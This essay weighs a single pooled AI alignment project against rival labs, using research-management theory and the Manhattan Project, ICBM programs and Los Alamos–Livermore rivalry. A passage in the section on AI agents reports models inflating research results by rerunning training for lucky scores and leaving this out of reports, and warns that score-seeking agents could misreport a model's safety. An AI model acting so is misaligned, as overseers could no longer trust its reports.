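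For that reason he rejects a common defense of working at a frontier lab, that the work advances alignment more than capabilities. The alignment work it speeds up is mostly the kind that can be divided among researchers, while the capabilities work shortens the time left for research that must be done in sequence. In his view, researchers who plan to solve alignment once they have a nearly dangerous model to study would have a few years at most.

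Readers of the post reasonably objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical science, while engineering is easier to divide, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests. Another reader replied that engineers can divide a problem only once someone has worked out what a solution would look like, and that nobody has done that for alignment.

Four years later, the record is mixed. Anthropic's success with training on ethical advice came from running many experiments, without a new theory of minds, but it was only a partial advance. The 25 years are also just an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of alignment is serial, and it could be two years or fifty.

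That uncertainty allows a partial reply to Soares in favor of separate labs. Suppose there are many possible lines of research, all of which would eventually succeed, and each takes between 10 and 40 years, with every length equally likely. One lab following one line would need 25 years on average. If four labs follow different lines, the first will finish after 16 years on average, and with nine labs, after 13. Parallel work can therefore save serial time when nobody knows which line is short. But the average can't fall below 10 years however many labs there are, and the benefit disappears if they all follow the same line.

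### Parallel trials and learning

The Air Force in Nelson's example knew what a good fighter plane was and could recognize one in a test flight. In *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, Sommer and Loch (2004) ask what happens when a team doesn't know everything that matters. They compare "selectionism", in which teams pursue several approaches independently and pick the best, with trial-and-error learning, in which a team changes its plans and even its goals as it discovers more.

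Their model distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. A project is complex if it has many parts that affect one another. It has unforeseeable uncertainty if the team can't list the factors that will decide whether it succeeds.

They simulate the work as a search over a rugged landscape. Each point is a possible design, and its height is how well that design performs. A team changes its design a little at a time and keeps going uphill until no small change helps. In a complex project, the landscape has many small peaks, and a team can easily get stuck on a low one. Several teams that start in different places have a better chance of finding a high peak, so a more complex project justifies more parallel trials when there is no unforeseeable uncertainty.

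Unforeseeable uncertainty can reverse this result. When a team is unaware of some of the factors that matter, a design that looks best may perform poorly in practice. The more the factors interact, the less a trial reveals about true performance, and the best number of trials may fall as complexity rises. Sommer and Loch find that if a team also can't test its designs in realistic conditions, trial-and-error learning is better than selectionism, which means trying several designs in parallel and choosing the best.

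Alignment seems to fit this description. Researchers can't list everything that makes a model behave well, and they can't safely run the tests that matter most. If four labs pick the method that does best in their tests, they may simply be picking the one that best suits the tests.

Sommer, Loch and Dong (2009), in *Managing Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty in Startup Companies*, checked these ideas against 58 startups in Shanghai. Ordinary risk planning was enough for companies with little complexity or unforeseeable uncertainty. When unforeseeable uncertainty was high, trial-and-error learning had the most potential. When complexity was high as well, parallel trials did better, but only if the company could wait to choose until it saw how each option performed in the market. An AI developer would have to delay that choice until the model was in real use, which may be too late.

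These results weaken the simplest case for several labs, in which each makes an independent attempt and somebody picks the best one. They don't show that one lab is better than four, since each of the four can also learn by trial and error. Pich, Loch and Meyer (2002), whose work this research builds on, argue that projects with inadequate information need both learning and parallel trials.

Learning by trial and error works only if a team notices its errors and survives them. Teams therefore benefit from finding failures early, in models too weak to do much harm, and from having enough time to correct them before the next model arrives.

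### Time at each level of capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related case for slower development. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as much time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They will therefore have done less safety research by the time AI reaches each level of capability.

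They also argue that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. They use a simple model from Carlsmith, which compares the most capable AI a developer has built with the most capable AI it could build safely. A developer can use evaluations to see when the first is about to overtake the second. But in a race it may go ahead anyway, and then the warning does little good. The same is true of containment and oversight methods that work only up to a certain level of capability.

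Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves offer a reasonable reply, which is that alignment research may depend on advanced models, both to study and to do the research. If so, slowing AI progress also slows alignment research, and a delay achieves less than it seems to. Some findings from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones at all.

This reply is strongest against delaying today's models and much weaker against a later pause. A developer that has just built a nearly dangerous model could spend a year studying it and putting it to work without losing the benefits of having it. Forethought and Soares disagree about which kind of research is the bottleneck, so Forethought wants to save the extra time for that stage, while Soares would rather have it now, when people can use it to develop better concepts.

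Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose a doubling of speed for simplicity, but it has turned out to be realistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a study of Anthropic by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (likely range 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Alignment researchers are getting as much done at each level of capability as before if AI has also doubled their speed, and less if it has helped them less.

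### What AI agents change

AI agents are good at research that can be split into separate tasks. They can run experiments day and night, and a lab with enough chips can start another thousand of them. They have already outperformed experienced researchers at fixing alignment failures that have public benchmarks.

They can save serial time too. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight AI research tasks included one kind that involves aligning models against adversarial prompts. In each task, the model decided what to try and a separate coding agent carried it out. The model could use one chip for up to 40 hours and ran one experiment at a time. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, had the same budget and coding agent.

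Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a series of experiments that would take an expert a year would take the model a little over five months. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that this isn't the same as having 2.3 times as many chips. Extra chips let a researcher run more experiments in each round, but working faster also allows more rounds, and each round can build on the last. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A run cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

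Agents would soon make Soares's 25-year pieces much shorter if those pieces consisted of experiments like these. But the tasks were designed to give quick, clear scores, and most of the hard questions in alignment have no such scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance. The comparison also understates the model, because the experts could see their scores.

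The agents didn't come up with new ideas, either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs also found none. The human experts didn't invent anything under these conditions, so the test can't show that people are better at it. The agents beat the experts by combining and adjusting known methods, which isn't the work Soares thinks will take longest.

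*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models can invent new methods. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models hadn't seen. After an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training, it achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

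Both models reported success after repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's report left them out. Newer models did better, but they had probably learned about the human technique in training and still fell short of it.

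Capabilities researchers can catch this kind of exaggeration by rerunning the method and checking the score. Alignment researchers often have no score they trust, so they have to read the work closely, which is hard to speed up by adding agents. Suppose 100 agents each finish one study a week, and a careful check of each study takes a person two days. Checking them all would take 40 people working full-time. Other agents could do some of the checking, but they might share the same faults.

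AI is also weak at choosing what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people in four fields went on to write. The AI proposals took up the same tasks and general methods but rarely the same concrete approaches, and reached only 18% of the human level at matching the field's ideas. When experts judged proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which suggests that the low match wasn't simply a sign of originality.

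Even people find it hard to judge alignment proposals. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for safety research, where the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A lab could train agents to predict these preferences, but the agents would also learn the researchers' mistakes.

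Accounts differ on how much people still decide. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Both could be true if the few decisions left to people are the important ones.

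Adding more agents will eventually stop helping, even if each one is excellent. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and that a million researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and can combine what they find. Copies of one model also tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually train agents whose ways of thinking vary more than people's do, but for now a pooled project that relied on a single model would have the same biases throughout its research staff.

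Agents nevertheless make time at the frontier more valuable, because a developer with good ones can do far more safety research in a month. Forethought's international proposal gives this as a reason to delay any slowdown until such agents exist, and argues that people could control or pay them even if they weren't perfectly aligned. That plan needs agents whose alignment research people can trust or check. An agent trying to get a better score could tell a developer that its next model is safe when it isn't, and the developer might end the slowdown too soon.

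## Parallel approaches under one sponsor in the atomic bomb and missile programs

The United States built its first atomic bombs and long-range missiles by paying several teams at different universities and companies to work on the same problem in different ways. Nelson used the atomic bomb as an example of parallel research, yet people who want a single pooled AI project often call their proposal "a Manhattan Project for AI". Both uses are fair, because the wartime project combined many approaches under one management.

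### Five routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of a material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction. In 1942 scientists had two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers would have to separate it using a tiny difference in weight. Plutonium was easier to separate because it differs chemically from uranium, but engineers first had to make it from uranium in a nuclear reactor, and nobody had yet built a working one.

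In May 1942, James Conant, a chemist who oversaw the research for the government, compared five routes. Three would separate uranium by spinning it in centrifuges, pushing uranium gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion) or bending beams of uranium with magnets (electromagnetic separation). The other two would make plutonium in reactors containing either graphite or heavy water. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, says Conant thought all five were about equally likely to succeed. Taking them all to production would cost $500 million.

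Conant expected some routes to be faster than others, perhaps by six months or a year, but he couldn't tell which. He also believed that Germany might be a year ahead and that a delay of three months could be fatal. Like the Air Force in Nelson's example, he was mostly paying to save time. According to Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb*, he also had a less scientific motive. He worried that researchers whose method he dropped would complain to the country's leading physicists, or even in public, which would have been disastrous for a secret project. President Roosevelt approved work on all the methods in June.

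The rankings soon changed. According to the US Department of Energy's (2010) history of the project, the electromagnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, took the lead that fall. The scientists' committee considered backing it alone until Conant talked them out of it. On November 12, the project's leaders canceled the centrifuge because vibrations kept breaking the test machine, and the committee ranked gaseous diffusion behind the pile and the electromagnetic plant. Six days later, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, asked a group of industrial experts for another review. They ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant.

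Vannevar Bush, who was responsible for the project's policy, reported the new plan in December. The National Security Archive's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) gives his estimates of $150 million for gaseous diffusion, $100 million for the piles and $10 million for the electromagnetic plant. In June, planners had hoped to narrow the choice to one or two methods within six months. They still had three, and Bush thought it unsafe to drop another.

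None of the three went smoothly. In late summer 1943, engineers still had no usable barrier for gaseous diffusion, so Groves reduced that plant's role and doubled the size of the electromagnetic one. In December he had to shut down the first section of the electromagnetic plant because its magnet coils were shorting out. By the end of February 1944, the second section had produced about 200 grams of uranium, only 12% of it uranium-235. By mid-1944, the whole project was spending $100 million a month, as much as Conant had expected a complete route to cost.

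### From rivals to stages

Part of the solution came from a method the project had rejected. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was enriching uranium by thermal diffusion, in which lighter molecules drift toward the hot side of a column. Bush and Conant had decided in 1942 that this would take too long to help. Roosevelt had also excluded the Navy from the bomb project, but the Navy kept funding Abelson's research because it wanted nuclear power for submarines.

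In the spring of 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that Abelson's method could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's plant.

By the following spring, the three methods of separating uranium had become three steps in one process. Thermal diffusion enriched the uranium slightly, gaseous diffusion enriched it further, and the electromagnetic plant completed the enrichment.

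| Method | Position in December 1942 | Role in spring 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | First priority, $150 million | Second step in enriching uranium |
| Electromagnetic separation | Small plant, $10 million | Final step |
| Centrifuge | Limited research | None |
| Thermal diffusion | Outside the project, under the Navy | First step |
| Graphite pile | Full-scale plant, $100 million | Source of plutonium |
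| Heavy-water pile | Heavy-water production as a precaution, $20 million | None in making the bombs |

Combining the methods made sense because the early and late steps had different requirements. Smyth explains that the early steps handle large amounts of uranium, so the equipment's size and power use matter most. Later, when much less material is left, it matters more that the equipment is convenient to run and doesn't hold the uranium for long. A method that was a poor choice for the whole process could therefore still be the best one for some of the steps.

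Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues that the usual theory of parallel research overlooks how managers can change and combine approaches during a project. Economists since Nelson had described managers who keep several options open until they know enough to pick the best. Groves and his colleagues also thought this way until the summer of 1944, when they began moving resources between approaches, combining approaches and adding one they had earlier rejected. Lenfle thinks combining the separation methods very probably saved the uranium route.

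The chemists who extracted plutonium did something similar on a smaller scale. They had two promising processes and chose the one based on bismuth phosphate. When a pilot plant showed that this process didn't work well for the concentration step, they used the other one, based on lanthanum fluoride, for that step.

Combining methods was unusually easy in these cases. All the uranium plants made the same product, and engineers could measure its quality as a percentage. One plant could use another's output without much redesign. Lenfle points out that if the parts of each solution depend closely on one another, managers may have to choose one solution or finish them all.

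The project also narrowly escaped a failure that duplication would not have prevented. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont was building three large reactors to the same basic design. The first started in September 1944 and shut itself down the next day because xenon-135, a gas that formed inside it, was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The other two would have had the same problem. DuPont's engineers had included many spare fuel tubes as a safety margin, which some scientists had called excessive caution, and filling them gave the reactor enough power to overcome the xenon.

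### The gun and implosion designs

Los Alamos also worked on two main designs for the bomb itself. The gun design would fire one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. It used familiar artillery technology, and the staff expected it to work with either material. The implosion design would use explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Nobody had done anything like it, so at first only a small group worked on it as a backup. Implosion got more support after the mathematician John von Neumann visited in late 1943 and argued that a faster implosion would need less plutonium and could tolerate more impurities in it.

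In April 1944, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Until then its scientists had tested only tiny samples made in a particle accelerator. Atoms in the reactor plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as those in the earlier samples. In the planned gun-type bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another, this would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Further tests gave the same result, and on July 17 the project's leaders gave up on the plutonium gun. The project could now make plutonium but had no bomb design that could use it, and it didn't have enough enriched uranium for a uranium gun.

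Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within two weeks, putting most of its staff to work on implosion. But he also told Groves that, in case the measurements were wrong, the laboratory should wind down its work on the gun so that it could restart within a month and lose no more than a month's progress.

Implosion remained very uncertain. *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019) found that the researchers lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an existing organization to run the experiments. The researchers nevertheless settled on a design by March 1945. On July 16, the Trinity test in New Mexico exploded a plutonium bomb with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. About three weeks later, the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki.

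If Los Alamos had waited for the plutonium gun to fail before starting on implosion, it would have lost more than a year of experiments. But the project would probably have produced a bomb in 1945 even without the plutonium program, its most expensive backup. In August 1944 Groves promised a uranium gun bomb by August 1, 1945, with one or two more by the end of the year, and he was confident enough in the design to use it without a full test. The plutonium program did allow the United States to make more bombs sooner, and in 1942 nobody could have known that the uranium route would succeed in time.

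### Atlas and Titan

The Air Force took a similar approach to the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In 1954, according to the U.S. Space Force, a committee chaired by von Neumann recommended reorganizing and speeding up Atlas, the only American ICBM then in development. The Air Force created a new organization under General Bernard Schriever to do this.

To save weight, the designers of Atlas made its metal skin so thin that the missile needed pressurized gas inside to keep its shape. Some engineers feared that it would crumple when the engines fired. Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency* (2020) reports that in July 1954 a scientific advisory board recommended developing an alternative. The Air Force hired the Glenn L. Martin Company in October 1955 to build Titan, a missile with two stages and a sturdier, more conventional body. Titan also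 offered more room for improvement and a second source of important parts.

Schriever had backups inside the Atlas program too. According to Air Force/Space Digest (1964), Atlas kept a guidance system that relied on ground stations while researchers developed a fully onboard one. The plans also called for a second supplier of booster engines. When Titan began, the Air Force moved many of Atlas's backup suppliers to the new missile, which gave Titan a head start.

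The fear about Atlas's skin proved unfounded. On Atlas's first flight, in June 1957, an engine failed and the missile tumbled, but the thin tank held together until a safety officer blew up the missile. By then the Air Force had decided to turn Titan into a complete weapon of its own. Atlas entered service in 1959 and Titan in 1962. By 1965 the Air Force had retired the original versions of both missiles in favor of the solid-fuel Minuteman, which was cheaper and more convenient.

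According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, critics complained that Titan duplicated Atlas and doubled the basic cost of the ballistic missile program without doing much for the country's defense. The exact cost of the duplication is hard to determine. At a congressional hearing recorded in *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961), the Air Force estimated its missile appropriation for the next year at $2.792 billion, but that total covered several missiles as well as spare parts and factories.

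Titan looks better as insurance, though that argument was stronger for starting the program than for finishing it. Suppose officials in 1955 thought that Atlas had a 20% chance of failing and that Titan would certainly work. Buying Titan made sense if having an ICBM on time was worth more than five times Titan's cost. But if Atlas's chance of failing then dropped to 2%, an ICBM would have to be worth more than fifty times Titan's remaining cost to justify continuing Titan as insurance alone.

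Titan had later uses that the critics couldn't foresee. An improved version, Titan II, served as an ICBM until 1987 and carried NASA's Gemini astronauts into orbit. Air University Press' *Assured Access* treats Atlas, Titan and a smaller missile, Thor, as the foundation of the Air Force's space launchers. These benefits are a weak argument for the original duplication, since the government could have paid for a second space rocket when it needed one.

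### Thor and Jupiter

The government had less control over its intermediate-range missiles, which were meant to fly about 1,500 nautical miles. In late 1955 the Defense Department approved two of them, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter, which Wernher von Braun's team designed. The Navy was a partner in Jupiter for about a year, then left to build its own missile, Polaris. In November 1956 the secretary of defense ruled that only the Air Force would operate land-based missiles of this range, so the Army was developing a missile for the Air Force to use.

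After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, the US government wanted missiles in the field quickly, so it ordered both Thor and Jupiter into production instead of choosing one. Thor went to Britain and Jupiter to Italy and Turkey, and the United States had withdrawn them all by the end of 1963.

Jupiter did contribute a better heat shield. The Air Force had at first chosen a heavy copper shield to absorb the heat of a warhead's fall back through the atmosphere. The Army used a lighter material that carried the heat away as it burned off, and showed in 1957 that this worked. The Air Force later switched to the same principle. In other respects the missiles were too similar for either to be much of a backup for the other. They used versions of the same engine, and failures of its fuel pump destroyed missiles of both types.

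Many accounts understandably treat Thor and Jupiter as a classic case of wasteful rivalry between the armed services, since two heat-shield teams would have cost far less than two complete missiles. But the Army's experience suggests that a separate organization may be more willing to pursue an idea the leading one has passed over.

### What the sponsor could do

The Manhattan Project's leaders had three powers that no one has over today's AI companies. They could see the results of every approach, move people and money between approaches, and stop work that was going badly. Lenfle considers powerful management of the whole project indispensable.

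Security rules kept scientists at one site from learning about work at another, and Hershberg writes that Conant was the only scientist who could judge the progress of the whole project. Los Alamos was more open internally. Its staff met weekly to discuss the laboratory's work, which helped them see how their tasks fitted together and probably made it easier to change direction in 1944.

Projects were hard to stop. Supporters of the centrifuge tried repeatedly to revive it after its cancellation. Schriever had what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls "virtually absolute authority" over the Air Force's ballistic missiles for five years, but Titan continued after the main worry about Atlas had gone. He had no authority over the Army's Jupiter. One government paid for all these projects, but that wasn't enough to ensure they could be stopped when the services had separate ambitions and supporters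 in Congress.

A central sponsor can also be wrong, and the Manhattan Project was lucky that it didn't control all American research on uranium. Groves could add thermal diffusion in 1944 only because another organization had kept developing it. If he had controlled that work too, there might have been no Abelson plant for him to copy. Canceling the centrifuge was a different kind of mistake. It was reasonable for a wartime project, but much-improved centrifuges later became the world's standard way to enrich uranium.

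The Air Force almost failed to develop the ICBM. Bair notes in a history of the program that the push for it came from outside normal military channels, and suggests this was partly because missiles would compete with manned bombers for money and missions.

These episodes support a mixed arrangement, with a strong sponsor for most of the work and some independent money for ideas that the sponsor rejects. Teams can compete under a single sponsor. In 1942, Berkeley, Columbia, Chicago and Virginia competed keenly to have the government choose their methods, and after the war the government set up a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. But Abelson's case shows the value of having another sponsor to turn to.

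The atomic bomb program was rushed even though it had only one sponsor. Groves skipped pilot plants and began building factories before the research was finished. Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research, put the first experimental reactor under a football stadium in Chicago without telling Groves or the scientific committee. They learned of it shortly before the test and let it go ahead after checking the calculations. The program hurried because of a German bomb program that, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, had foundered by mid-1942 and never got beyond the laboratory. American leaders had little reliable information about it until late in the war. A pooled AI project that feared a foreign rival could take similar risks, and might also misjudge how close the rival was.

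### Successes are easier to study

People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked, and Lenfle chose it partly because it was a major breakthrough and partly because it was already the standard example of parallel research. It is therefore a poor case for estimating how often the strategy succeeds, though it is still a good one for learning how managers handled several approaches.

Suppose governments ran twenty urgent programs with parallel approaches, and four succeeded. Someone who studied only those four might conclude that parallel approaches caused the success, even though sixteen other programs used them and failed. To learn whether parallel approaches help, they would also need to know how often programs with a single approach succeeded.

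Parallel approaches under one sponsor have also failed. Between 1946 and 1961, the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The government paid General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to work on two different ways of using a reactor to power a jet engine. No plane ever flew on nuclear power, and President Kennedy canceled the program. Far fewer people cite it than the atomic bomb and missile programs when they discuss how to organize research.

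Not every success depended on parallel approaches, either. Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil (2014) compare the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile, in *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects*. They find that the Manhattan Project's managers explored several solutions at once, while the managers of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process.

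In *Lost Roots* (2010), Lenfle and Loch credit the early bomb and missile programs with combining parallel trials and learning from errors, and regret that modern managers have largely abandoned this approach. In a later essay, *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, they accept that some of those successes might be impossible to repeat with the same methods. The projects were national priorities and had fewer interested parties to satisfy. A pooled AI project would have to deal with shareholders, customers, several governments and a public that already uses the technology.

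### Where alignment differs

The bomb's designers knew fairly well what they were trying to make. By December 1942, physicists put the chance that uranium-235 would explode at 95% or better. They were mostly uncertain about how to produce enough of it and assemble it fast enough. Alignment researchers have no theory that gives them similar confidence in any method, and they disagree about which properties an aligned model should have.

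The lack of an agreed target makes it harder to tell which approach is ahead and when to stop funding one, but it may also be a reason to try several. Lenfle quotes the engineer David Marples, who argued that people understand a difficult problem only by attempting solutions, and probably need to try at least two very different ones to see what the problem is. Two alignment teams with different methods might learn more about what alignment requires even if neither method succeeded.

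Alignment also has no equivalent of the Trinity test. The Trinity scientists knew within seconds that their design worked, and a failure would mainly have wasted plutonium and time. AI developers can't safely run the test that would show whether an alignment approach works, so even a sponsor with all of Groves's authority could shut down the right approach or put everyone to work on one that only appeared to succeed.

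Some alignment methods seem easy to combine, like the uranium plants. Developers can filter the text a model learns from, then train it to reason about ethics, then monitor what it does in use. A method too weak to solve the problem alone might still be useful as one stage. But nobody can measure how aligned a model is after each stage the way engineers could measure the percentage of uranium-235, so it is hard to know how much each method adds or whether they all miss the same flaw.

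The leaders of a single AI company can already combine methods and move researchers around in this way, but nobody can do so across companies. Groves heard about Abelson's experiments, sent a team to look at the plant, and had a contractor building a much larger copy within months. Anthropic can't inspect and copy an unpublished method from Google like that.

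## Two rival weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Livermore

From 1952 until the early 1990s, two American laboratories competed to design nuclear warheads. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had built the first atomic bombs. Livermore, in California, opened because some influential scientists thought Los Alamos needed a rival. Their rivalry is probably the closest historical parallel to today's frontier labs, since each had its own experts and methods and badly wanted to beat the other.

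### The fight over a second laboratory

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the physicist Edward Teller urged the United States to build a hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms and can be far more powerful. He didn't think Los Alamos was doing enough, so he lobbied the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, for a second laboratory.

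Opponents feared that a new laboratory would take scarce weapons designers from Los Alamos and slow the work there. In December 1951 the commission's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, turned Teller down. According to Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), their attitude disappointed Thomas Murray, one of the five commissioners, who flew to Berkeley to sound out Ernest Lawrence, the head of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory. By then the Air Force was also backing Teller.

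Lawrence offered something more modest than Teller wanted. Hacker (1993) explains in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* that Lawrence already had a site, a former naval air station where a contractor was building him a giant accelerator to make bomb material. The accelerator never ran reliably, and the commission canceled the program in August 1952. But a group of young Berkeley physicists had used the site to prepare a difficult measurement for a 1951 nuclear test, and the measurement had succeeded. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, later testified that this group's existence helped change their minds. A laboratory that could recruit mostly from Berkeley would take fewer people away from Los Alamos.

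Livermore opened in September 1952, mainly to support Los Alamos, with 123 employees and a budget of $600,000. Two years later it had more than a thousand employees and a budget of $14 million.

Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable hydrogen bomb design in March 1951, and Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale device on November 1, 1952, when Livermore was two months old. These dates cast doubt on the view, which Washington Monthly attributes to historians, that the rivalry gave the United States the bomb sooner. Livermore's own designs came later, though the threat of a competitor may have hurried Los Alamos.

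### From fizzles to smaller warheads

Livermore's first designers had little experience and deliberately explored ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Their tests in Nevada in 1953 and at Bikini Atoll in 1954 released so little energy that observers mocked them as "fizzles". Science & Technology Review's *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) includes a photograph of the first test's tower, which the explosion only bent.

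The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) treats these failures as evidence that Livermore was taking a fresh look at weapons design. Inexperience surely contributed too. Either way, the new laboratory needed a patient sponsor. Livermore's budget doubled in the year of the Bikini failures, and its designs began to work in 1955 and 1956.

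By the end of the 1960s, most of the warheads in the US strategic arsenal were Livermore designs. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies credit this rivalry with much smaller and lighter hydrogen bombs that could fit on long-range missiles and even submarine-launched ones. Later competitions improved safety, for example through explosives that are less likely to go off by accident.

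It is hard to know how much of this progress depended on having two laboratories. Los Alamos was also making its warheads smaller, and the military would have pressed a single laboratory to do the same. But Livermore pursued designs that Los Alamos had rejected or neglected, and the military chose many of them.

### The Polaris warhead

The W47, the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile, established Livermore as an equal of Los Alamos. According to a participant's account published by the Naval Submarine League, the Polaris team proposed cutting the payload to less than 850 pounds, from 3,500 pounds for Jupiter, the Navy's earlier choice. With the smaller payload, lighter guidance and better solid fuel, the missile could fit upright inside a submarine.

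This plan needed a warhead that didn't exist yet. According to the encyclopedia article *UGM-27 Polaris*, Teller promised the Navy a suitable one, while Carson Mark of Los Alamos made a more cautious estimate. Teller's boldness astonished his colleagues at Livermore. The Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless supported his estimate, and the Navy gave Livermore the job in June 1957.

Livermore kept its promise, and the Navy received its first 16 warheads in July 1960. Four months later, the submarine USS George Washington went on patrol with 16 armed missiles. Livermore had been willing to promise more than its established rival, Los Alamos, and this helped the Navy get a weapon that the Soviet Union would find very hard to destroy in a surprise attack.

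The warhead also had serious defects. In November 1958, the United States stopped nuclear testing for almost three years. Livermore had not yet made the W47 "one-point safe", meaning that if its explosive went off at a single point by accident, there would be no significant nuclear explosion. Without tests, the designers couldn't develop a new design that met this standard, so they added a mechanical safety device that had to move out of the way before the warhead could work. Other warheads had used such devices successfully.

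Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), all Livermore officials, write in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that chemical corrosion later stopped the device from completing its movement in many of the warheads that inspectors sampled. "A large fraction" of the W47s would therefore be duds, and the number was growing as the warheads aged. They don't give an exact figure. Engineers couldn't find a practical repair for the mechanism, so they replaced the primary, the part of the warhead that starts the nuclear explosion, with one that was already one-point safe. The warhead also had two other defects.

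| Defect in the W47 | How people found it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The safety device stuck | Checks on sampled warheads | Replaced the primary and tested the new design |
| The nuclear material corroded | Routine maintenance | Ran a test to set a safe limit and removed warheads that exceeded it |
| Nuclear antimissile weapons could damage the primary | A nuclear test of such effects | Changed the design and tested it |

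In May 1962 a submarine launched a Polaris missile with a live warhead, which exploded over the Pacific as planned. This was the only complete test of an American nuclear missile from launch to explosion, and one success was little evidence of how many other warheads would fail. If, hypothetically, 40% of them had been duds, a single test would still have had a 60% chance of succeeding.

The pause in testing explains much of what someone who distrusts rivalry might blame on a young laboratory that promised too much. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, another Livermore paper, argues that the W47 entered service without adequate testing, but Los Alamos made a similar mistake during the same pause. After two accidents killed six people, it switched its W52 warhead to a safer explosive and relied on calculations and nonnuclear experiments to check the new design. The W52 entered service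 in April 1962. When Los Alamos finally tested it, the explosion was far too weak for military use.

Miller and colleagues report that, among designs that entered service after 1958, 6 of Livermore's 16 (38%) and 9 of Los Alamos's 25 (36%) later needed nuclear tests to identify or solve a problem. Livermore was the more daring laboratory, but its weapons don't seem to have been less reliable overall.

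The W47 gives less support to the idea that rivals catch each other's mistakes. Miller and colleagues say its known defects were found through maintenance, sampling and testing, and don't mention a warning from Los Alamos. At the time, the laboratories reviewed each other's work infrequently and informally.

The two laboratories also made some of the same mistakes. Both underestimated how radioactive decay inside a warhead would affect its performance, which caused problems in six Los Alamos designs and one Livermore design. In tests, an aged warhead from each laboratory gave only half its expected yield. Both laboratories made this error despite having independent management and a culture of doing things differently.

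### Checking each other's work

Los Alamos did expose one famous mistake at Livermore. In the 1980s, Livermore was developing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which Teller and others promoted as a way to shoot down missiles. After Livermore had run preliminary tests, Los Alamos showed that the concept wouldn't work. Few other organizations had the knowledge and access to secret information needed to find the flaw.

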